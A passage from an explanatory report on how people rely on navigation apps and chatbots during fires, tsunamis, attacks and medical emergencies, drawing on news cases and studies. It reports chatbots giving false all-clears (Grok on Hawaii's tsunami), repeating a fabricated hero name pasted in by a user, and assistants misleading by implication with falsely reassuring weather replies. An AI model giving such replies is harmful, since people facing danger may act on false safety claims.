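recommends the hillside road unless someone marks it as closed or the penalty exceeds 25 minutes. People normally treat the absence of other cars near a fire as a social cue that something may be wrong. To the software it is only a shorter travel time.

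A USA Today reporter was driving to the Getty Center, a museum near the Skirball Fire, when the Google-owned app Waze suggested back streets that led towards the flames, according to HotHardware's *Google's Waze Navigation Rerouting AI Directed Drivers Through Raging California Wildfires*. The usual motorway route was closed. A police officer had blocked the road Waze suggested, but the app did not yet show that closure. The reporter was making a detour, not escaping the fire, so the case is closer to ordinary driving than to an evacuation. It also doesn't show what the reporter would have done if smoke had been the only warning.

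Waze responded by closing roads in the app with the help of the city's transport department, and by offering evacuation routes and information about shelters. A Mashable article in the AI Incident Database (2017) reported around 110 closed road segments on Thursday 7 December, and Carrier Management (2017), an insurance magazine, reported about 150 the same day. Closures entered by hand work well for a bridge that has been missing for nine years, provided that someone acts on the reports, but they are less suited to a fire, which can cross another street before an official has finished entering the last closure.

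A routing app could nonetheless make an evacuation safer by preventing a crush like the one at the Station nightclub. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google Maps steered drivers in ten American cities away from about 100 congested road segments per city. For six months, the app used the changed routing on some days and the usual routing on others. The change altered the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips, but speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%.

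Enough drivers evidently took the new routes to shift the traffic. These routes took about as long as the usual ones, and the drivers had no reason to refuse them, so they relied on the navigation without deferring to it. The same method could spread evacuees across several safe roads or keep them out of a burning district. It could also send them into a burning district, because drivers would be no better able to tell a good diversion from a bad one than they were in the experiment.

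The woman at the edge of the hill town would face the conflict after she had decided to leave. Her neighbours are queuing on the valley road, but her phone routes her along an empty road over the ridge. The empty road may be better, but only if the app has current information about the fire. Haze above the ridge and the absence of other cars would both be reasons to join the queue.

### The missing denominator

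News archives contain journeys that went wrong but leave out the drivers who reached a barrier and turned back, and the far greater number who arrived without incident. Researchers would have to divide the number of drivers who followed a dangerous instruction by the number who received one to find out how often drivers defer to navigation. If an app sent 1,000 drivers towards a missing bridge and 999 stopped, the newspaper story about the one who didn't would read the same as if the app had sent only two drivers there and one had stopped.

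The Hickory case illustrates the missing group. If Google Maps was routing drivers over the collapsed bridge when the resident reported it in September 2020, it could have sent others there for at least two years before Paxson died. Some of them presumably turned back or already knew about the bridge, but nobody counted them.

The same gap affects comparisons within the archive. Lin and colleagues infer that drivers away from home face a substantially greater risk from their 78% share of the classified incidents. These drivers' incident rate would be about three and a half times that of locals if they made half of all journeys with navigation, but the same as that of locals if they made 78% of them. People probably use navigation more in places they don't know, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, so the real difference may be much smaller than the raw share suggests.

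Journalists' choices also affect which crashes appear in the archive. Single-vehicle crashes made up 57% of the archive, compared with 15% of a representative American sample of police-recorded crashes. Navigation may well cause unusual accidents, such as trucks hitting low bridges. But its role is also easier to notice when a car ends up in a swamp than when a driver brakes late while glancing at a map, which may be recorded as an ordinary collision. Reporters' interest in deaths could inflate the share of fatal incidents, while the deaths of lone drivers could lower it, because those drivers cannot explain that they were following the device's directions.

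Lin and colleagues add that navigation has probably saved many lives by guiding people to help and keeping them from getting lost. Early reports about chatbots, including *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* (Williams, 2026), also leave out successful uses, because hikers who plan a trip with a chatbot and come home safely do not make the news.

Navigation companies could fill part of this gap, because their software detects when a driver leaves the recommended route. They could count how many drivers the app sent onto a road that later turned out to be closed or on fire, and how many of those drivers turned away before the hazard. Establishing what the drivers could see would still require roadside cameras or interviews.

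## Chatbots during disasters and attacks

News reports about chatbots in disasters reveal even less about people's behaviour than reports about navigation. A car in a riverbed at least shows which way the driver went, but a screenshot of a chatbot's wrong reply doesn't show how many people believed it or what they did next. Surveys and interviews provide some evidence of who asks chatbots for help in a crisis, but hardly anything documents what people do with the answers.

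### The false cancellation in Hawaii

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Pacific coast, and authorities around the ocean began warning coastal areas of a tsunami. Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, repeatedly told users that the authorities had cancelled Hawaii's warning, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*. One post gave the time of the cancellation as 3.23pm and added, "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe."

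The table compares that claim with the official times from the County of Kaua‘i, the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG MSIB Tsunami Evacuation Order* (2025) and the Hawaii Tourism Authority's *Tsunami Update #2* (2025).

| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.43pm | The National Weather Service issues the warning |
| 3.23pm | The warning ends, according to Grok |
| 7.17pm | Expected arrival of the first waves |
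| 10.38pm | The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center downgrades the warning to an advisory |

At 3.23pm the first waves were almost four hours away, so the lack of impacts was no reason to think Hawaii was safe. The 10.38pm advisory still warned of strong currents and dangerous waves.

Four minutes after making the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska, so people who asked about the same warning minutes apart could have received opposite answers. Users also reported errors in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, although one critic had deliberately triggered the summary by adding "+ai" to the search. Google replied that its search results update automatically as new information appears online.

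The sea can look normal for hours before a distant tsunami arrives, which can seem to confirm a false all-clear to people on the shore. The evidence against Grok's claim came from phone alerts, official websites and traffic heading inland. Some of these sources were unreliable too. Government Technology's *Hawaii Plans Improvements to Tsunami Response Protocol* lists websites that don't crash under high demand and fewer broken sirens among the planned improvements. A resident who couldn't load the official page may have relied on Grok because nothing else was available.

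No report identifies anyone who stayed near the shore because of Grok's posts. The only users on record noticed the mistake and complained. The waves caused no major damage, so anyone who stayed would probably have been unharmed, and the lack of casualties doesn't show that everyone else ignored the posts.

The documented problem that day was too much evacuation. *Hawaiʻi Tsunami Panic* (Angarone, 2026) describes the city of Honolulu's report on its response, which estimated that 92% of vehicle traffic on Oʻahu during the jam was unnecessary. Many people didn't need to leave, and others could have gone to a higher floor of a tall building. Nobody died in the evacuation, and most of the congestion in the main evacuation zone had cleared by the time the first wave was due.

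If a false cancellation had kept 100 of those drivers off the road at random, about 92 would have had no safety reason to drive. Keeping those 92 off the road would have reduced traffic, but the other eight would have been in danger if the waves had been large. The same message can be harmless or deadly depending on the reader's address, and Grok's general statement about Hawaii did not account for that.

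### How a chatbot comes to repeat a false report

X did not respond to a reporter's request for comment, so explanations of the tsunami error are inferences. A chatbot that searches the web builds its reply from pages and posts written at different times about different places. Outdated information is reassuring at the start of an emergency, because a page from 2.30pm shows no warning, and alarming at the end, because a page from 10.30pm still shows one.

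The chatbot could have produced the 3.23pm claim by combining sources, for example attaching a cancellation notice from an earlier tsunami, or from another coast, to current reports about Hawaii. It could also have repeated another user's false post. An outdated page alone would not explain the claim, since no accurate page from that afternoon could have reported a cancellation.

A better-documented case of a chatbot repeating a false report followed the December 2025 attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney, where two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event. A bystander named Ahmed al Ahmed took a gun from one of the attackers, but Grok told some users that a man called Edward Crabtree had done it. Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* traces this claim to an apparently AI-generated news site registered on the day of the attack. Grok gave the right name when a user first asked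 who the hero was. A second user then pasted in the site's false article, and Grok repeated its story. It later gave the invented name to other people, including someone asking about a children's book.

Grok also claimed that a verified video of the struggle showed a man climbing a palm tree and that another scene came from a cyclone, according to The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025). It corrected the second error only after a user pressed it to look again.

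Grok's serious errors concerned who had done what and whether images were genuine. Users shared one of its replies to support the lie that an injured survivor was an actor. None of the reported replies covered where to run or whether the shooting was over, so the case is not evidence that people under attack defer to chatbots. It does show that a chatbot can repeat one user's falsehood to others within hours.

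DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users frequently asking Grok to verify and explain popular posts. MPR News (2025) reports that when NPR showed several chatbots an image that people had linked to the same war, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly replied that it came from elsewhere but then attributed it to the wrong military operations. Claude replied that it couldn't authenticate the content, which doesn't answer the user's question but also doesn't discourage them from checking elsewhere.

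Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* reports that the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at Britain's Alan Turing Institute counted at least 15 major crises with AI-enabled information threats between July 2024 and December 2025. These threats included fake videos as well as chatbot errors. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that Grok wrongly labelled a police video of a London protest as fake, and that this claim received two million views. The number of views does not show how many people believed the claim or acted on it.

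The centre's report calls on the British government to develop a crisis response strategy for AI (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). It also suggests that, during an incident, chatbots display a pop-up warning that their answers are unreliable. Permanent disclaimers have a poor record, but a warning that appeared only during an incident would at least be unusual enough to notice.

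In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) proposes that authorities announce the end of an emergency as deliberately as its beginning, with consistent branding and digitally signed messages. People who knew what a real all-clear looked like would have reason to doubt one that came only from a chatbot.

### When officials use chatbots

Checking a chatbot's answer against an official source helps only if that source doesn't rely on chatbots itself. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the American Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot-made graphic showing where a narrow band of very strong winds might strike. The graphic was wrong. According to *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026), the manager had wanted to focus local attention on the risk in his county.

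The article does not report any harm. This error exaggerated or misplaced a danger, whereas Grok's concealed one. But residents who saw the graphic had less reason to be suspicious than Grok's users did, because it came from the person responsible for warning them. If they had checked a chatbot's answer about the winds against the county's graphic, they might have mistaken two AI-generated claims for independent confirmation.

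Bittle reports that most emergency agencies do not allow staff to use generative AI, but experts think that many use it anyway. Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) found that some agencies had approved tools, while staff elsewhere used personal chatbot accounts because the rules were unclear. Emergency managers worried about accuracy and over-reliance.

Emergency managers also have a good reason to want help. Officials tend to write alerts in jargon and leave out information they assume the public already knows, according to Bittle. A chatbot could help clarify a correct alert. Asking one for the meteorology is riskier, because an emergency manager may be no better than a resident at noticing a mistake in a wind map.

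### Who asks a chatbot in a crisis?

Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults used chatbots at least sometimes in February 2026, compared with 33% who had ever used one in 2024. That roughly limits how many people could turn to a familiar chatbot in an emergency, though others may read an AI summary they didn't ask for. No survey appears to have measured how many residents consulted a chatbot during a particular disaster.

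Individual accounts show that some people consult chatbots during emergencies. During Israel's bombardment of Tehran in June 2025, a woman there asked ChatGPT where in her flat to shelter, according to Michigan Public (2025). She had used it so often that it had details of her home, including where the furniture was, and it told her which room was safest. ChatGPT sometimes still worked in her building when Google and other search engines did not.

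She was in real danger, and nothing in the account suggests that the advice conflicted with what she could see or hear, so this is a case of reliance rather than deference. Her question about the safest room was also relatively suitable for a chatbot, because the answer depended on the layout of the flat and general knowledge about explosions. The chatbot had no good answers when she asked whether her building would be a target.

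Humanitarian volunteers in Sudan draw a similar distinction between general knowledge and current conditions. For *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 89 members of the Emergency Response Rooms, a volunteer network that provides food, medical help and other aid during the war. They also interviewed 15 members, nine of whom had used generative AI in this work. In the survey, 55.1% said they used generative AI, 33.7% said they did not and the rest were unsure.

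The volunteers recruited one another through their own contacts, so these percentages do not represent the whole network of more than 26,000 people. Much of the use interviewees described was for reports, budgets and project plans, but some was because they could not reach an expert. One volunteer imagined a girl having a seizure when no doctor was present and travelling to one would put her life at risk. He said the quickest option would be to ask an AI.

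Another described a real case in which he was inspecting solar panels at a dialysis centre without a measuring tape or a colleague, and doubted that he could safely return. He used Google's Gemini to estimate how shadows would fall on the panels, and later discussed the result with the engineer, who had already allowed for the problem. In an emergency such as the seizure, there may be no chance to check later.

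Ali and colleagues conclude that war makes generative AI most useful where its outputs are hardest to verify. Telling people to consult an expert may therefore not be enough to reduce over-reliance.

Only 41.6% of volunteers agreed that AI-generated information was usually accurate, and 70.8% agreed that it usually needed checking. One medical coordinator said, "AI does not know the actual situation." She asked volunteers on the ground what their communities needed and used AI to help organise the information.

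However, the interviewees may be less cautious than they say. Several said they kept sensitive information out of AI tools, but three of them also described work that appeared to involve uploading names, numbers or original records, though they may have removed identifying details first. Still, this resembles the case of the airline pilots who could state the rule for diagnosing an engine fire but didn't apply it.

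Poor access can also keep people from using a chatbot, whether or not they trust it. Only 44.9% of the volunteers reported sufficiently stable internet access, and one who had worked near the front line said that armed groups treated having a phone as a crime in itself.

### Hikers who planned with a chatbot

Mountain rescues have become the most familiar stories about people getting into danger after consulting a chatbot. The hikers in these cases got most of the chatbot advice before the trip, when they had time to check it, so the cases are better evidence about careless planning than about decisions under pressure.

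In August 2026, three novice climbers set out at 3am for the summit of Mount Shasta in California, expecting a climb of eight or nine hours. They had relied on Gemini for their route and packing list. *Rangers Warn Hikers to Stop Using AI to Plan Wilderness Trips* (Barmann, 2026) reports that climbers on Shasta should turn back by noon wherever they are, but the three continued and reached the top at about 7pm. They got lost in the dark, and one fell and hurt his knee. Rangers reached them the next morning.

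The sheriff's office said Gemini had advised the three men to bring far less food and water than they needed. The advice might have been closer to adequate for the eight-hour climb they had planned. They also kept climbing for seven hours past noon, which was a separate mistake. Neither Barmann nor Peterson (2026), in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, reports that Gemini recommended this. The men phoned the sheriff's dispatcher an hour into the descent, when they urgently needed directions.

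Peterson also describes a 16-year-old whom a helicopter crew rescued from a ledge on Crown Mountain in British Columbia. News stories focused on his use of Claude to plan the trip, but he later said he had also used Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails. This makes it hard to say how much Claude contributed to his getting stuck.

A case on Mount Shasta comes closer to deference. A woman pitched her tent near a "No Camping" sign and told rangers that she was allowed to be there because an AI had said so. If she had seen the sign and still believed the chatbot, she trusted it over direct evidence. But she gave this explanation after the rangers had found her, so it may have been an excuse. She was also in no danger and under no time pressure.

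Chatbot use among hikers seems to be rising. The superintendent of Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming told Peterson that the share of visitors who reported using AI for travel information had gone from zero to 26% in about a year. Rescue numbers show no matching rise. Mount Shasta was heading for an average year, with about a dozen rescues. Wyoming had recorded 312 search-and-rescue calls by late October 2026, compared with full-year totals of 466 in 2025 and 377 in 2024.

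The Wyoming figure that Peterson describes as a fall covers only about ten months, while the figures for earlier years cover all twelve. At a constant rate, 312 calls by late October would mean about 385 by the end of December, below the 2025 total but slightly above the 2024 total. Even a real fall would not show that chatbots were harmless, because weather and visitor numbers also affect how many people need rescuing.

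### Experiments with flood and hurricane messages

Researchers have begun to test how the public responds to chatbots in simulated disasters, but have mostly measured what people think and intend. *How Does Chatbot Use Affect Perceptions of Crisis Situations?* (Bruns, 2025) summarises two such experiments, which Shupei Yuan presented at a conference in October 2025. In the first, 433 participants each used one of three versions of a flood information page based on the American government's ready.gov site. One version was static, one had a comment box and one had a chatbot.

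People who used the chatbot version were less willing to evacuate, which Yuan explained in terms of perceived fairness. The chatbot made the process of getting information seem fairer, which was associated with a lower sense of risk, but it made the outcomes seem less fair, which was associated with less willingness to evacuate. Yuan suggested that the chatbot's limited range might have been responsible, since people may have kept receiving the same information.

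The result raises the possibility that a chatbot can reduce people's readiness to leave even when its information is sound. It does not show deference, because the chatbot gave no wrong advice for participants to reject. A follow-up with 190 participants, using a different chatbot designed to vary the two kinds of fairness, found no significant effects.

That null result is weak evidence against the first result, because the second experiment tested something different and was small. Even if Yuan had split the 190 people into only two equal groups, the experiment would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. A smaller effect could still matter in a flood that threatens thousands of households.

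In July 2025, researchers outlined another experiment, which would compare how people judge mistakes by an AI and by a person. They planned to show 420 people from a disaster-prone community a hurricane alert on a simulated social media feed. The alert would come from either an AI or a human source, and half of the participants would see a shelter address and route that locals could easily recognise as wrong. The researchers expected participants to judge the AI's mistakes more harshly, but the outline contained no results.

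This design sets an AI's message against something people know for themselves, but it measures ratings of credibility and emotion and what people said they would do, not what they did.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people follow a chatbot's advice when it conflicts with smoke, rising water or a departing crowd. Researchers could adapt existing simulations to test this. In the virtual flood of Arshaghi and colleagues, for example, participants could carry a phone on which a chatbot recommended wading across while the crowd took the bridge. Comparing their movements with and without the phone would show how much the chatbot affected their choices.

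### Testing the answers

A person's risk also depends on how often the chatbot gives bad advice. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested this in November with an assistant built on Claude. The test replayed 117 cases, including 69 with real alerts from the US National Weather Service, 32 with no alert and 16 outside the United States. A reply counted as false reassurance if it suggested calm conditions while an alert was active.

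| Could the assistant see the alerts? | Instructions | Falsely reassuring replies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Those of the finished product | 0 of 66 |
| Yes | Neutral | 0 of 69 |
| No | Neutral | 26 of 69 (37.7%) |
| No | Neutral, plus an instruction to disclose that it couldn't see alerts | 31 of 69 (44.9%) |

Access to the alerts eliminated false reassurance in these cases. Instructing the assistant to disclose its blind spot did not reduce it, and the slight increase could easily be due to chance. This weakens the case for having assistants open with their doubts, because it shows that developers cannot assume a model will stop giving reassuring replies when instructed to be candid.

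The replies misled by implication, as a reply would if it described a pleasant evening for a walk during a tornado warning. None explicitly denied that there was an alert. Such errors are hard for users to notice and for software to count. An automated text search missed 53 of the 57 falsely reassuring replies that Fadurudeen identified by hand. He was the only rater and wrote the final categories after a first pass through the replies, so another rater might have reached somewhat different totals.

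The assistant could also be too alarming. With access to alerts and neutral instructions, it raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases without an alert. With the product's own instructions, it did so in none. Suppose that one in every 100 questions arrives while an alert is active. The neutral version would raise about 87 false alarms for each real one,

99 × 0.875 = 86.6,

and an alarm would mean that there was about a 1% chance of a real alert, scarcely more than before the user asked. Users would soon learn to ignore it, including on the day when it was right. An emergency assistant therefore needs both current alerts and instructions for interpreting them. Fadurudeen also found that systems of this kind can mistake the weather service's test messages for real alerts.

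Earlier tests asked chatbots for general advice instead of current information. For *RESPONSE*, Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) collected 1,789 sets of answers from people who looked at pictures of disasters and suggested what to do immediately, after a week and after a month. GPT-4's answers beat the human ones in 37% of cases for immediate action and 58% for longer periods. The researchers also tested Claude 3, and both models are now several generations old.

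The 37% figure measures how often people preferred GPT-4's answer to a person's, so GPT-4's advice was not necessarily wrong in the other 63% of cases. Most of these evaluators were not emergency experts, and every answer had to fit into 15 words. In one example, the question was what to do first after a river flood disrupted transport. The human answer was to announce the flooding, and GPT-4's was to seek higher ground and avoid the water. Evaluators judged GPT-4's answer more correct but less useful and less sufficient, though it was surely the better advice for someone standing beside the river.

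### Chatbots built for emergencies

An official chatbot could have current alerts and information about what other residents are likely to do. Many existing emergency chatbots instead offer fixed menus or prepared answers triggered by keywords. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *CrisisChat* describes a prototype that accepts ordinary questions and recommends shelters during floods.

Most shelter-finding tools send each person to the nearest open shelter, which can fail if everyone follows the advice. In a hypothetical example, 600 people need shelter and half of them ask a chatbot. Shelter A is one kilometre away, shelter B is four kilometres away, and each can hold 400 people. The chatbot can send all 300 of its users to A without exceeding the limit by its own count. But if the other 300 people also go to A because it is closest, 200 will have to leave, perhaps through rising water.

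CrisisChat is meant to prevent this by using flood forecasts and population data to predict where people will go, including people who don't use it. It then balances the distance to each shelter against its predicted crowding. In the example, it would send 100 of its users to A and 200 to B, so that everyone would have a place.

Those 200 people would have to trust the chatbot, even though they might see their neighbours walking to the nearer shelter while it told them to travel four times as far. Deferring to it would be right in this case. If half of them went to A anyway, 100 people would arrive at a full building. The chatbot could help by explaining that the nearer shelter will probably fill up within the hour, but users would have no easy way to check that prediction.

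The developers must also decide whom to send further away. A route that reduces crowding for the whole town may be worse for a particular family, especially one with a small child or no car. In Yuan's first experiment, people who thought the outcomes were less fair were also less willing to evacuate. If residents suspected that the chatbot's routes favoured other people, some might stop following its advice, even when it could save them.

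CrisisChat is still a prototype, and its developers are seeking further funding. They want to let residents report blocked roads and flooding, with photographs, so that emergency managers can act on the reports. These could correct an outdated map within minutes. They could also introduce false information, as the user who pasted the Crabtree article did, so the developers plan to check reports before passing them on. During a fast-moving flood, the chatbot may keep sending people towards a blocked road while a report about it is being checked.

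## Asking a chatbot whether a medical problem is urgent

Chatbot advice about medical urgency is easier to score than advice about which shelter to go to. A family may never learn whether it went to the right shelter, but doctors can agree beforehand whether a set of symptoms calls for waiting, an appointment or an ambulance, a choice called triage. Under-triage is advice that is not urgent enough, such as telling someone with a heart attack to see a doctor next week, and over-triage is advice that is too urgent.

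People already use chatbots when deciding whether to seek medical care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by the health policy organisation KFF in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

### People with a chatbot and people without one

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide how urgent a medical problem is. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

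The 1,298 participants, all adults living in the UK, imagined having the symptoms, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did no worse at choosing a response, and about 43% of responses were right across all four groups. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot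 users named one, then about 47% of the control group did. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones know more medicine. But Bean and colleagues found that a model's score on medical exam questions poorly predicted how well people did when using it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

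### Where the conversations went wrong

The first drop in performance came from details that participants left out. In conversation, the three models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, well below their results with the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. Participants added symptoms later in only seven of those.

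The second loss came after the chatbot replied. A relevant condition appeared in about two-thirds of conversations but in only about a third of final answers. The replies were hard to use, so this drop doesn't necessarily show distrust. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33, of which 38.7% were on it, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. They don't seem to have deferred to the chatbot or to have had good grounds for overruling it.

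Some replies were wrong. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also differed in how they treated the chatbot. One explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another apparently held back a detail to test its suggestions. Participants would have chosen the right response more often if they had all copied the answers that the models gave to the full scenarios. More deference would therefore have helped, but only if the chatbot had all the facts. If a man types that his chest hurts but leaves out last week's long flight, the advice he gets won't take the flight into account.

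### Giving up a correct answer

Bean and colleagues did not record what participants thought before they consulted the model, but Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) did in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. They recruited 600 people in Germany who had no professional medical training and showed them a real patient's description of symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then read advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada and chose again.

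Ada raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, the share barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%. Of the 36 participants who began with the right answer and then read wrong advice from ChatGPT, 14 gave up their answer, a rate of 39% by the strict measure of over-reliance. This rate falls between those in Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks about incomes and reoffending.

After reading ChatGPT's advice, 13% of participants chose more urgent care and 4% chose less urgent care. The reported percentages imply that 15 of the 22 people with an emergency scenario chose emergency care beforehand and 20 did afterwards, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Meanwhile, the share who correctly chose self-care fell from 16.3% to 8.1%.

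Interviews with 24 other people suggest why. Those who felt sure about the symptoms saw little reason to consult anything. When advice sharply contradicted what they expected, some gave up trying to reconcile the two and decided to see a doctor quickly. A patient who finds that a chatbot's advice conflicts with common sense can ask someone qualified to settle it, but the woman watching smoke over the ridge may have nobody to ask.

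People also miss errors about dangerous symptoms. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 written exchanges with a chatbot. Of these participants, 27% thought a wrong reply about chest pain was accurate, and 36% thought the same of a wrong reply about a headache with disturbed vision. The researchers decided which replies were wrong without asking a clinician to check. Tentative wording made little difference, because participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident anyway. The large effect of "I'm not sure" on trivia questions may therefore not carry over to medical advice.

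### How often chatbots miss emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the service 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. For each version, it had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

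The chatbot under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%) and over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 (64.8%). In the over-triaged cases, it mostly advised booking an appointment and never advised going to an emergency department.

The emergency figure comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each described with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma reply, ChatGPT Health mentioned an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, it recognized the emergency in all 128 responses. It seems to have trouble with emergencies that are still developing, which is also when a patient is most likely to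 be unsure.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that the test resembled an exam because it forced the chatbot to pick a letter and banned it from asking questions. They put the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses in the original format. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer in prose, and 21% when they required a single letter in reply to the same rewritten messages.

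Every miss in the prose answers was advice to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". The doctor who audited the answers also did not think the asthma cases clearly required an emergency department. So the 51.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often people with emergencies will get dangerous advice. However, the study cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

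About 60% of the prose answers were conditional, for example telling the patient to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was above a certain level. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that this is a sensible first reply, since a patient can take the reading and write back. But participants in Bean and colleagues' study often failed to mention symptoms to the chatbot or to use its suggestions. A frightened person might read "get seen today" and stop before reading the condition under which they should go to hospital sooner. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study had no human users, so it could not measure how often that would happen.

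Two other 2026 tests found fewer missed emergencies but frequent over-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases. In 5.5% of responses to emergencies, the chatbots recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of emergency care. Of all their errors, 97% overstated the urgency. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in nearly every answer, including all 23 missed emergencies, so asking them how sure they were would not have exposed the mistakes.

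*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 models on 45 descriptions of medical problems that people had posted online. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was right only 52% of the time. It gave 217 wrong answers out of 450, and 216 of them overstated the urgency.

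| Test | Chatbots | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, asthma and ketoacidosis | ChatGPT Health | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, textbook emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 0 of 128 |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, asthma and ketoacidosis, original format | Six models | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, same illnesses, answers in prose | Six models | 50% |
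| Weilnhammer and colleagues, psychiatric emergencies | 15 models | 23 of 415 (5.5%) |
| Kopka and colleagues, two real emergencies | GPT-5.2, two settings | 0 of 40 |

The 45 online descriptions reflect the usual mix of problems that people look up, and two of them (4.4%) were emergencies. At that rate, about 44 of every 1,000 people asking a chatbot would have an emergency. At the psychiatric test's error rate, two or three of those 44 would get advice that was not urgent enough. At ChatGPT Health's error rate for asthma and ketoacidosis, 23 would.

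Missing an emergency is far worse than wasting an appointment, so some over-triage (rating cases as more urgent than they are) is justified. But regular users may start to ignore a chatbot that tells nearly everyone to see a doctor, as people may ignore weather warnings after repeated false alarms.

Alternatives to chatbots also make mistakes. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recommended going to hospital in all five emergency cases. The National Health Service's online symptom checker did so in four. In the fifth, a sudden, severe form of glaucoma, it recommended a call with a nurse.

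### When a relative plays the symptoms down

A companion who dismisses an alarm can keep someone from leaving. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether a similar social cue could affect the chatbot's answer. In half the versions of each case, the patient's message said relatives or friends thought the symptoms were minor.

In borderline cases, where doctors considered two neighbouring levels of urgency acceptable, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and in 8 of 240 without one. The study reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). It found no significant effect in clear cases.

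The effect on patients would be smaller than that ratio suggests. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, so less urgent advice can have followed the remarks in at most 21 of 240 responses, or about 9%. Of the 32 shifted answers that followed a remark, 30 were still within the range that doctors accepted.

If an opinion mentioned in a question sways a chatbot's answer even slightly, the user could count that opinion twice. When a man writes that his wife thinks his chest pain is indigestion, and the chatbot replies that it can wait until tomorrow, the reply may partly repeat her view. He could ask again without mentioning her opinion, though someone in pain is unlikely to think of that.

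### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical knowledge should make wrong advice easier to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

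Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the fall in those cases was about

(90.5 − 76.1) × 2 = 29 percentage points.

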